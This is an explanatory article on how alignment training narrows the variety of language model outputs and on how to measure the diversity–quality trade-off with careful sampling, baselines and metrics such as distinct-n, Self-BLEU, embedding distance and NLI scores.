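# Output diversity and quality in aligned language models: how to measure the trade-off

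## What quality and diversity mean for an aligned language model

An aligned language model has been trained further, after its initial training on text, to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This further training usually makes each answer better, but it also tends to make the answers to one prompt more alike. When they become much more alike, researchers call it diversity collapse, or mode collapse. Part of the change is often just bad answers disappearing. Distinguishing that from a real loss requires a precise account of what the model does when it answers and what quality and diversity describe.

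### Policies and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a rule π that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Researchers call this rule a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Two differently trained versions of the same model are two policies.

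Two settings, temperature and top-p, change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. With temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. With top-p, the program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest.

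A diversity figure means little without its sampling settings, which differ between studies. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which narrows the output of any policy.

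### From base model to aligned model

A base model has learned only to predict text. It can continue a prompt in many ways, some of them wrong or useless. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, and it usually combines several of the following stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example responses from people or other models, and train the model to make those responses more probable. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, an open model family that Karouzos and colleagues studied, developers used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two teacher models.

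Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from human judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements as a score, and then adjust the policy to score higher. A penalty discourages the policy from departing from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started from. Kirk and colleagues write the full reward as

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

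where RM is the reward model's score and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, 0.05 in their experiments. The penalty does not remove the pull towards a few answers, because the best policy under this formula still favours high-scoring responses exponentially.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and β plays the same role as in RLHF. RLHF and DPO are the two main forms of preference optimisation.

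In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program replaces the reward model. It compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or tests the code the model wrote by running it. The reward often depends only on whether the answer is correct, so two quite different correct solutions get the same reward. Developers may also drop the penalty at this stage, as Olmo 3's did. How much diversity each stage removes varies with the training data.

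### One response, or a set of them

Quality is how good a single response is by a stated standard, such as correctness, a reward model's score or a human rating. Diversity is how much the responses in a set differ on a stated dimension, such as wording or meaning. The dimension matters because two summaries can make the same points in almost entirely different words.

An evaluation should measure both quality and diversity. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a model can do well on accuracy or win rate while giving the same response to a prompt every time. Diversity alone is also a poor guide, because random strings of words differ greatly from one another.

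There are three common ways to put the set together, and they measure different things.

The usual one takes many answers from one model to one prompt. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, applied a diversity measure D to each group of 16, and averaged:

diversity per prompt = (1/N) · Σ D(answers to prompt i), with N = 500

Where the word diversity stands without a qualifier, it means this.

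Diversity across prompts is D applied once to a collection of one answer per prompt. It falls when a model uses the same tone and layout for every subject. In Kirk and colleagues' tests on summaries, RLHF greatly reduced diversity per prompt compared with supervised fine-tuning, but reduced diversity across prompts much less.

The set can also come from different models, or from different people using them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The responses formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity in meaning between two different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*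 (2026) defines homogenisation as reduced diversity across users' outputs, which may show in their claims, themes, examples or phrasing.

High diversity of one kind does not guarantee high diversity of another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) notes that in conversation it is desirable for different users to get different responses, while each user wants an assistant that stays consistent with their own preferences.

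### An example with eight answers

Suppose a prompt has eight possible answers, four good ones that score 1 and four bad ones that score 0. The base model gives each answer a probability of 12.5%. The aligned model gives 90% to one good answer, 2% to each of the other three good ones and 1% to each bad one. Average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.96.

An answer with probability p appears at least once in n requests with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over the four good answers gives the number of different good answers a user can expect to see. The last row of the table adds another aligned policy for comparison, with a probability of 24% for each good answer and 1% for each bad one.

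| Policy | Average quality | Different good answers in 3 requests | In 10 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 1.32 | 2.95 |
| Aligned, 90% on one good answer | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.55 |
| Aligned, even over the good answers | 0.96 | 2.24 | 3.74 |

A user who asks once is far better off with either aligned policy than with the base model. A user who asks three or more times sees more different good answers from the base model than from the concentrated policy, although half of the base model's answers are bad. If a thousand users each ask once, the concentrated policy gives about 900 of them the same answer.

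Sampling settings can reduce diversity further. If each answer is a single token, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the concentrated policy's favourite, because its probability alone reaches the required total. The user never sees the other three good answers, however often they ask. The base model keeps all eight answers at the same setting. Raising the concentrated policy's temperature to 2 increases the number of different good answers in ten requests to about 2.7, but lowers average quality to 0.77. Measuring both at many temperatures gives the policy's trade-off curve.

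The even policy is as good as the concentrated one and much more varied. It is still less diverse than the base model when all eight answers are counted, because it almost never gives the bad ones. Losing bad answers is not a problem, which is why it is useful to measure effective diversity, which counts only responses that pass a quality threshold.

Real models show a similar gain in reliability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model answered correctly in 56% of attempts and the Think version in 93%. Given 16 attempts per problem, every model they tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once.

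### Who is affected

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that as a larger share of users relied on an AI model, the average quality of their answers generally rose but the diversity of the whole collection fell, most steeply where users simply copied its answers. When asked for hypotheses about why the stars might be disappearing one by one, people working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The model's three sample answers all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

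AI's effect on diversity depends on which part of the writing it helps with. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. Writers who received AI ideas earned higher ratings than people writing without AI, but their metaphors were more alike. Writers who thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to explain it produced metaphors almost as varied as those written without AI. Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more diverse than the native speakers', but the researchers detected no such difference when writers received AI ideas. The higher ratings give each writer a reason to use AI ideas, even though doing so makes the group's metaphors less diverse.

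Low output diversity is also a problem for people who generate synthetic data. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random person with a name, a birthplace and a job, and more than a tenth of the people were called Astrid. A model trained on such data will learn the same skew. The problem also affects researchers who want to replace survey participants with simulated ones. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* explains that a simulated population is only useful if it captures how much real people differ. Dong and Yakura simulated their participants using personas built from the participants' real backgrounds, and their best simulation reached 75.3% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI.

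Repeated-sampling search draws many answers and keeps one that passes a test, or the one that occurs most often, so it gains little from sixteen copies of one solution. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version of Olmo 3 scored higher than the Instruct version with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with sixteen (95.7% against 98.2%). *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduces the number of different answers even on questions the model has not yet solved, where different answers would help a search most.

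A model's answers may leave out users with minority views or backgrounds. Dhingra describes how models tend to write about majority groups when the prompt is unspecific, and calls the result erasure. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI support can steer users towards the model's favoured viewpoints and shift culturally distinct writing towards more dominant styles. A general diversity score is a weak test for this harm because it shows that answers have become more similar but not which viewpoint is missing.

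### When low diversity is right

For many prompts, a model's answers should agree. A question about the capital of France has one correct answer, so answers that differ from it in substance are wrong. A model that refuses to help with a weapon should refuse however the user words the request. Businesses often need a customer service chatbot to give the same reply to the same question. Some variation is harmless even when answers should agree. For example, two programs can look different and compute the same result.

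A single prompt can call for consistency in one part of the answer and variety in another. Dhingra gives the example of managing severe chronic pain. The medical facts and dosage limits should be the same in every answer, but the range of treatments should be wide. It therefore makes little sense to set one target level of diversity for a model. The target should depend on the task, and sometimes on the part of the answer.

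### One selected policy or a mixture

Developers usually have several policies to choose from. This population of policies can include models trained with different random seeds, models with different adapters (small sets of extra weights on a shared model) and models from different developers. Developers usually deploy the one with the highest quality score, called the selected policy. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) observe in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning also looks for one best policy, even when a task allows several good strategies. A mixture of policies keeps the population and draws one member at random for each response.

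In the eight-answer example, mixing policies can increase variety without lowering quality. Suppose each of four policies puts 90% of its probability on a different good answer and is otherwise built like the concentrated policy in the table. Each has an average quality of 0.96 and gives about 1.5 different good answers in ten requests. Picking one of the four at random for each request puts 24% on each good answer, which is the even policy in the last row, so variety more than doubles while average quality stays at 0.96.

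That result requires four equally good policies that each prefer a different answer. If all four prefer the same answer, the mixture behaves like any one of them. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring true diversity when their training overlaps. If some policies are weaker, the mixture's average quality falls below that of the best one. Nguyen and colleagues found that an assistant drawing on five models and a pool of personas preserved more diversity than a single model in most, but not all, settings.

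The best policy can also change from prompt to prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measures diversity coverage, a score that combines the diversity and quality of a set of answers. The best single model reached 23.8%, while picking the best model for each question would reach 33.0%. Choosing a model at random cannot be expected to match the 33.0%, which assumes the ideal choice for every question.

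A fair comparison must also test the selected policy at higher temperatures, which increase its diversity. A mixture is worth the extra overhead only if it offers more diversity than the selected policy can reach at the same quality.

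## Choosing the tasks and drawing comparable samples

Before computing any metric, an evaluator has to decide which differences between answers matter for the task and draw answers from every policy in the same way. Mistakes here can make two policies look different when they aren't, or hide a real difference.

### Deciding which variation to look for

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into eight categories and states, for each one, what a user would regard as a meaningful difference between two answers. The paper calls this functional diversity.

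| Category | Example prompt | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct answer the model gives |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice. | The option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
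| Open design problem | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | The solution strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements (in a story: plot, genre, setting) |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or perspective |

Assigning a prompt to a category takes some care. Even the first example is ambiguous, because Mexico is the largest Spanish-speaking country by population and Argentina is the largest by area.

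To test the categories, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Half the people saw the category's definition and half used their own judgement. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the definitions are close to what people already consider a real difference. The researchers left out maths problems with a checkable solution because the annotators lacked the maths skills to judge them. The rule that such answers should vary in method is therefore based on the researchers' own judgement.

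Dhingra is more wary of variation in reasoning, because some chains of steps will lead to wrong results. An evaluator can respect both positions by comparing methods only among correct solutions.

Dhingra's framework has four contexts, which differ in what the answer is for. The first example prompt below is Dhingra's, and the others are illustrations.

| Context | Aim | Example prompt | Is variation wanted? |
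|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Correctness | Who is the CEO of Microsoft? | No, except in wording |
| User-facing | Usefulness and novelty | Suggest a name for a bookshop. | Yes |
| Societal | Fair representation | Describe a surgeon's morning. | Yes, in who the surgeon is |
| Safety | Robustness | How do I break into my neighbour's house? | No, the model should always refuse |

A question that looks factual can still belong in the user-facing row. Dhingra places "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" there because both Joe Biden and Donald Trump held the office that year.

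The context also affects which answers to collect. For the surgeon prompt, repeated answers to one wording show whether the surgeon is nearly always the same kind of person. For the safety prompt, the evaluator should also reword the request many times, because a model that refuses one wording fifty times may comply with another.

An evaluator who looks for the wrong kind of variation can usually tell from the scores. On factual prompts, accuracy will fall as diversity rises. A measure of diversity in wording may rise on story prompts even though readers keep finding the same plot.

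### Choosing the prompts in advance

The evaluator should fix the list of prompts before seeing any answers, because a striking example chosen afterwards will tend to overstate the general effect. If it does, the effect will weaken as other prompts are added. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the "metaphor about time" example from Jiang and colleagues. They chose eleven other topics before collecting data and asked 15 models for metaphors about all twelve. Answers from the same model were most alike for time, with an average similarity of 0.85, and least alike for food, with 0.74.

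Small changes in wording matter too, so researchers should publish their exact prompts. The original paper's text gives the prompt as "Write a metaphor about time", but the prompt file has "involving time". Schaeffer and colleagues tried both on the same 13 models and found that "involving" made the pooled answers modestly more varied.

Test items from popular benchmarks may also have been in a model's training data, so the model may repeat a memorised solution. Karouzos and colleagues checked their 15 tasks for sequences of 13 words that also occur in the post-training data. Nine tasks had an overlap of 2% or less, but six, including HumanEval and two sets of competition maths problems, had up to 30%. Their findings were similar for both groups. A fall in diversity only on the tasks with more overlap would suggest memorisation.

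### How many answers to draw

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, usually with 500 prompts per task. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 100 prompts. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 56% chance of appearing at least once among 16 answers and a 92% chance among 50. Any score that counts different answers therefore tends to rise with the size of the set, so two such scores are comparable only when the sets are the same size. The average similarity between pairs of answers doesn't tend to change with the size of the set, although it is noisier in a small one.

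Comparing samples of different sizes can reverse a ranking of their diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues used one method to cluster answers by meaning in two collections of metaphors about time, one from an earlier study and one of their own. They found 42 clusters in the earlier study's 2,150 answers and 31 in their own 750, so the earlier collection looked more varied. When they cut it down to 750 answers from 15 models, to match their own, it had only 16 to 18 clusters.

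If a selected policy gives 50 answers, a mixture of four policies compared with it should also give 50 in total. Drawing 50 from each member would produce 200 answers, and the larger sample would make the mixture appear more varied even if all four members were identical.

Fifty stories from one opening give a precise estimate for that opening but little information about any other. More answers per prompt therefore cannot replace more prompts, and margins of error should reflect the variation between prompts.

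### Temperature and top-p

An evaluator can isolate the effect of training by sampling from every policy with the same settings. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The evaluator can instead use each developer's recommended settings, which produce outputs closer to what users receive.

The choice of sampling settings can greatly affect diversity on individual tasks. Switching the Olmo 3 base model from its recommended setting (temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7) to Karouzos and colleagues' shared setting lowered its average diversity in meaning by 11%, which is small compared with the 62% lost in the first stage of training the Think version. But diversity fell by about a third on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose by almost 10%, possibly because the looser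 top-p outweighed the lower temperature.

A shared temperature below 1 also reduces diversity more in some policies than in others. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers. The base model gives the less likely one a probability of 40%, and the aligned model gives it 10%. At temperature 0.6, these become 34% and 2.5%. The aligned model's chance of producing the second answer at least once in 16 attempts falls from 81% to 33%, while the base model remains almost certain to produce it. Part of the measured gap between the models then comes from the sampling setting. A gap that grows as the temperature falls is a sign of this effect.

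Sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 1 draws from the policy's own probabilities, so it is the best main setting for studying the effects of training. The evaluator can add several other temperatures to plot the trade-off curve, and the recommended settings to measure differences that users would notice.

Researchers cannot always match sampling settings exactly across commercial models. Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together, so Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for the six Anthropic models they tested. Two of their 15 models also became unavailable before a follow-up test, which is a good reason to save every raw answer with the exact model name and settings.

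### Prompting a base model

A base model may respond to "Write a story" with more instructions, or with a web page about writing competitions. The evaluator therefore has to give it text that the desired answer would naturally continue. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked aligned models for a story beginning "Once upon a time", and gave base models those words to continue. Many of the base models' outputs were still off topic or low quality.

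For a maths problem, the evaluator can write the question followed by the word "Solution:". Another common technique is to put a few solved examples first. These make the base model more reliable, but it may copy their method or style, which lowers the diversity the evaluator wants to measure. Changing the examples between calls reduces this problem but adds some variety of its own. If the base model's diversity changes sharply when the examples change, the score depends more on the prompt than on the policy.

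Aligned models normally receive the prompt inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, while base models normally receive plain text. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Yun and colleagues (2025) which found that chat templates themselves can cause diversity collapse. Also testing the aligned model on the base model's plain-text prompt helps to separate the template's effect from that of alignment training. If much of the diversity gap between the models disappears, the template caused that part of it. The quality of these outputs needs checking too, because the aligned model is working in an unfamiliar format.

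### Separate calls and shared contexts

Sampling each answer in a separate call keeps earlier answers out of the model's context. The answers are then independent draws from the policy, as the definition of diversity per prompt assumes. The evaluator should check that the software does not reuse a random seed or return a stored reply, since either would produce exact copies.

The alternative is to ask for several answers in one context. Jain and colleagues describe two ways to do this, either requesting several different answers at once or using follow-up prompts to request another answer each time. They tailor the request to the task, asking for a new solution strategy in maths and for changes of tone, genre or point of view in stories. The earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. This is a reasonable way to measure how many ideas a model can produce when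 asked, but the answers are not independent draws.

Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories in one context made the output of aligned models more diverse, though still less diverse than that of the base models. Sampling one policy in a shared context and another in separate calls would therefore make the first look more diverse because of the prompt. Its answers would contain almost no repeats in the shared context, but the repeats would return if it were sampled in separate calls.

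### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed these traces before computing any score. Otherwise, a model that always gives the same short answer could look diverse because its traces differ, and its outputs would be far longer than those of a model that answers directly.

Turning off reasoning cut the Think model's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 percentage points, so it changes the policy under test and is not an equivalent solution.

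In maths, the method is the part that should vary, and if the final answer is just a number, removing the trace removes the only record of the method. The prompt should therefore ask for a written solution, and the evaluator should store the trace separately. Some traces will use up the length limit before the model gives an answer. The evaluator should count these as failed answers, because leaving them out would overstate the model's quality.

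### Length, broken text and chat formatting

Length affects many diversity measures. A long text repeats common words, which lowers the share of distinct ones. A long story also has room for more detail, which can make two stories look more or less alike depending on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues compared average length and diversity across tasks and found no clear relation. Answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were both about 140 words long, but diversity on TruthfulQA was twice as high. Length could still affect a comparison between two models on the same task.

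A more direct test is to check whether longer answers are also more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompts in five ways, and the median answer length ranged from 0.74 to 3 times the original. The rewording that increased diversity most produced the shortest answers, so extra length could not explain the gain. If diversity does rise with length, the evaluator should set a word limit and compare answers of similar length.

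Broken text can look very diverse because there are many ways to be wrong. On HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average difference in meaning between programs, where 0 means identical. The base model scored 0.411 over all its programs and the final Instruct model 0.093. Among correct programs the scores were 0.123 and 0.091, so the gap shrank from 0.318 to 0.032. If a diversity score drops sharply when failures are removed, much of the measured diversity came from those failures. Removing incorrect answers can also change which prompts count, since a prompt needs at least two correct answers to form a pair. It is therefore best to compare two policies on prompts where both have at least two correct answers.

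A similar problem arises when an evaluator sorts answers by idea and some answers fit no category. In the rewording test, the most common idea fell from 39% of all answers to 18–20% under the strongest rewordings, but the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to 39–45%. Among classifiable answers, the most common idea's share fell only from 48% to 34–35%. An evaluator should report the unclassified share beside the result.

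Chat formatting can raise or lower the diversity score. Answers look more alike if they all open with "Here is a metaphor" and end with an offer to revise it, and they can look more varied if some models reply with a list of options. In the time example, 132 of the 750 answers were lists of several metaphors, all from five of the 15 models. The effective number of different comparisons (the number of equally common ones that would be just as varied) was 6.23 with the lists and 1.86 without them. If the variety disappears when each answer contributes only one idea, the lists produced it. The prompt should ask for exactly one answer and nothing else, and the evaluator should remove any remaining openings and closings from all policies' answers by the same rule.

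### The random-pair baseline and a stricter one

Answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, so a similarity score needs a baseline that shows how much of the similarity comes from the prompt.

Evaluators often measure similarity with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, and is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same prompt usually had an average similarity above 0.8. For reference, they give a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Most of those pairs combine answers to different prompts, and the current version of the paper describes the figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

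Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the random-pair measurement on answers from the earlier study and got a median of about 0.11. They then built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Its median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering method did. Depending on the method, 20% or 32% of these pairs were above 0.8.

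The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. If s is the measured similarity and b the baseline, then

excess similarity = (s − b) / (1 − b)

gives the share of the distance from the baseline to identical text. For a measured similarity of 0.80, it is 78% with a baseline of 0.11 but only 33% with a baseline of 0.70. Some excess remains in the real data. The same-prompt pairs in the earlier study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

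Each prompt needs its own baseline. With the clustering method, the similarity of pairs with different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another, so a fixed threshold of 0.8 would label some prompts as collapsed whatever the models wrote. If nearly every policy appears to have collapsed on the same few prompts, the evaluator should first check the baselines for those prompts.

The stricter baseline also has weaknesses. Sorting answers into finer ideas tends to raise it, because near-identical answers then count as different. It also comes from models' answers, so it includes any style the models share. Answers from people would show how much variety to expect, but they are hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants and dropped it because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

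### A sampling plan for two prompts

The plan below compares a base model, a selected policy and a mixture. The evaluator draws 50 answers per prompt from each system, in separate calls at temperature 1 and top-p 1, then repeats this at temperatures 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, and once at each developer's recommended setting. A full evaluation would use at least several dozen prompts of each kind.

| Decision | Story prompt | Maths prompt |
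|---|---|---|
| Prompt for aligned models | Write one story of about 200 words that begins "Once upon a time". Give only the story. | How many divisors does 196 have? Give one complete written solution. |
| Prompt for the base model | The words "Once upon a time" | The question, then "Solution:" on a new line |
| What should vary | Plot, setting, characters and genre | The method: prime factors, a full list or pairs of divisors |
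| What should stay the same | The opening words and the approximate length | The result, 9 |
| Reasoning trace | Remove and store | Remove and store; compare methods in the written solution |
| Length | Cut every story at the last full sentence before 250 words | Cut the base model's text where it starts a new question |
| Which answers pass | Coherent stories, rated by someone who does not know which system wrote them | Solutions with the result 9 and valid steps |
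| Random-pair baseline | Stories paired with answers to unrelated prompts | Solutions paired with answers to unrelated prompts |
| Stricter baseline | Pairs of passing stories with different plots | Pairs of passing solutions with different methods |
| What to report | Diversity of all stories and of passing stories, pass rate, median length | Diversity of all solutions and of passing solutions, accuracy, median length |

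## Automatic measures of diversity and what each one misses

After collecting the samples, the evaluator measures how much the answers to each prompt differ. Automatic measures often give conflicting results because they compare different things, such as words, overall meaning, individual claims or the model's probabilities.

Five short answers to the question "Should I move to the city?" are enough to show the disagreements.

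| | Answer | Compared with answer A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, move to the city. | |
| B | Yes, move to the city. | Exact copy |
| C | Relocating there is worth doing. | Same advice in other words |
| D | Don't move to the city. | Opposite advice in nearly the same words |
| E | Rent there for a month. | A different suggestion |

Most readers would find three pieces of advice here: go, stay away, or try it first.

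### Distinct-n and its length correction

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n pools all the answers and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number:

distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

The five answers contain 25 words, of which 15 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.60. They contain 20 two-word sequences, of which 13 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.65. The measure takes little compute and detects copying well, but it does not account for meaning. For example, answer C adds five new words even though it repeats the advice in A, while answer D reverses that advice and adds one.

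Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD):

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words if each word were drawn at random from the vocabulary, with all words equally likely. With a vocabulary of 30,522, a random text of 3,000 words would contain about 2,857 different words, and one of 30,000 words about 19,100. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.64 even though the source was the same, while EAD would stay at 1.

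The correction can separate systems that have the same distinct-n score. On a set of everyday conversations, two of the dialogue systems that Liu and colleagues compared had a distinct-1 of 2.35%. One averaged 8.7 words per reply and had an EAD score of 4.80%, while the other averaged 9.9 words and scored 5.23%. For the five answers about the city, EAD is still 0.60, because 25 words drawn at random from such a large vocabulary would almost never include a repeat.

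EAD's correction for length is only approximate because real language does not use all words equally often. EAD held steady across lengths on film subtitles but still fell with length on Twitter data. An evaluator can check for a remaining length effect by computing EAD on shorter and longer excerpts of the same answers.

### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. It takes the geometric mean of the matching shares for each n-gram length, and lowers the result if the text is too short. Self-BLEU, which *Texygen* (2018) introduced as part of a platform for comparing text generators, treats the other answers as the references:

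Self-BLEU = (1/K) · Σ BLEU(answer i, the other K − 1 answers)

A lower Self-BLEU means more diversity. With runs of one and two words, A and B each score 1 because they are identical. Answer D shares four of its five words and three of its four two-word runs with A, so it scores √(0.8 × 0.75) = 0.77. C and E share only the word "there" and no two-word run, so both score 0. The average is 0.55. Self-BLEU therefore scores the opposite advice as a near-copy and the paraphrase as completely new.

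Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of answers, because an answer gets a high score if it closely matches any one of the others. The choice of n-gram length can also change which model looks more diverse. In *Texygen*'s results, the model SeqGAN looked slightly less diverse than TextGAN when the score used runs of up to two words (0.950 against 0.942), but far more diverse with runs of up to five (0.489 against 0.746). The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work reporting that Self-BLEU detects mode collapse poorly.

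The software needs checking as well. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that the official code used the right references only on its first run. After the researchers changed this, every model scored exactly 1, which is what would happen if each text were among its own references. A quick test is to run the code on a few unrelated sentences, which should score close to 0.

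### Mean distance between embeddings

To compare meanings, an evaluator can convert each answer to an embedding and average the cosine distance over all pairs:

mean distance = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

Here eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. Suppose an embedding model gives a similarity of 1.00 between A and B, 0.90 between D and either A or B, 0.80 between C and either A or B, 0.70 between C and D, and 0.60 between E and any other answer. The average similarity over the ten pairs is 0.75, so the mean distance is 0.25.

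These values are invented, but real embedding models also place opposites close together. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" with the same sentence containing "not" and found a similarity of 0.94. When they instead replaced "information theory" with "quantum theory", which makes a different claim, the similarity was 0.805.

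Embeddings also carry little information about layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with whether both answers used lists, and −0.02 with whether both used headings. It would therefore miss the sameness in a model that gives every reply the same bulleted format.

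The average also doesn't show how the answers are grouped. If four answers consist of two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other, the average similarity is 1/3. Four different answers that each have a similarity of 1/3 to the others give the same average.

### Contradiction scores

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier reads two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) used its predictions to score diversity. They ran the classifier on every pair of answers in both orders and added up the results, counting +1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 for an entailment.

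This measure separates A from D, which word overlap and embeddings do not. But it gives the five answers a total of 0, because the entailments among A, B and C contribute −6, the contradictions between D and those three contribute +6, and E is neutral to everything. Five answers on unrelated subjects would also score 0. Stasaski and Hearst tried a version that counts neutral pairs as +1, which would give 8 for the five answers about the city and 20 for the unrelated ones.

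That version also has a weakness. Stasaski and Hearst used two test sets built by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant. In one, a sampling setting such as temperature controlled how varied a model's answers were. In the other, people wrote sets of answers with similar or different content, always in varied wording.

| Measure | Correlation with the sampling setting | Correlation with variety of content |
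|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Mean embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI, neutral pairs count 0 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI, neutral pairs count +1 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Distinct-n follows temperature closely but is a poor guide to content. Counting neutral pairs as diverse pushes the NLI score in the same direction.

Karouzos and colleagues used the classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts and rescaled the result:

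NLI diversity = 1 − average of [P(entailment) − P(contradiction)]

A score near 0 means the answers entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on average, and more than 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. For long answers, the researchers compared the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on, so the same points in a different order may look unrelated. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think version of Olmo 3 scored above 1. The researchers could not tell whether it was expressing several legitimate views or contradicting itself, because that requires someone to read the contradictory pairs.

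### Counting different meanings

Many readers would want to know how many different ideas the answers contain. An evaluator can group equivalent answers into classes and count the classes. The five answers about the city form three classes: {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}.

*NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark for varied answers, reports this count as distinct_k, where k is the number of answers. The benchmark's developers had 1,100 pairs of answers labelled by hand and trained a classifier to recognise equivalent answers, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025). *String Seed of Thought* (2025) used the benchmark with eight answers per prompt.

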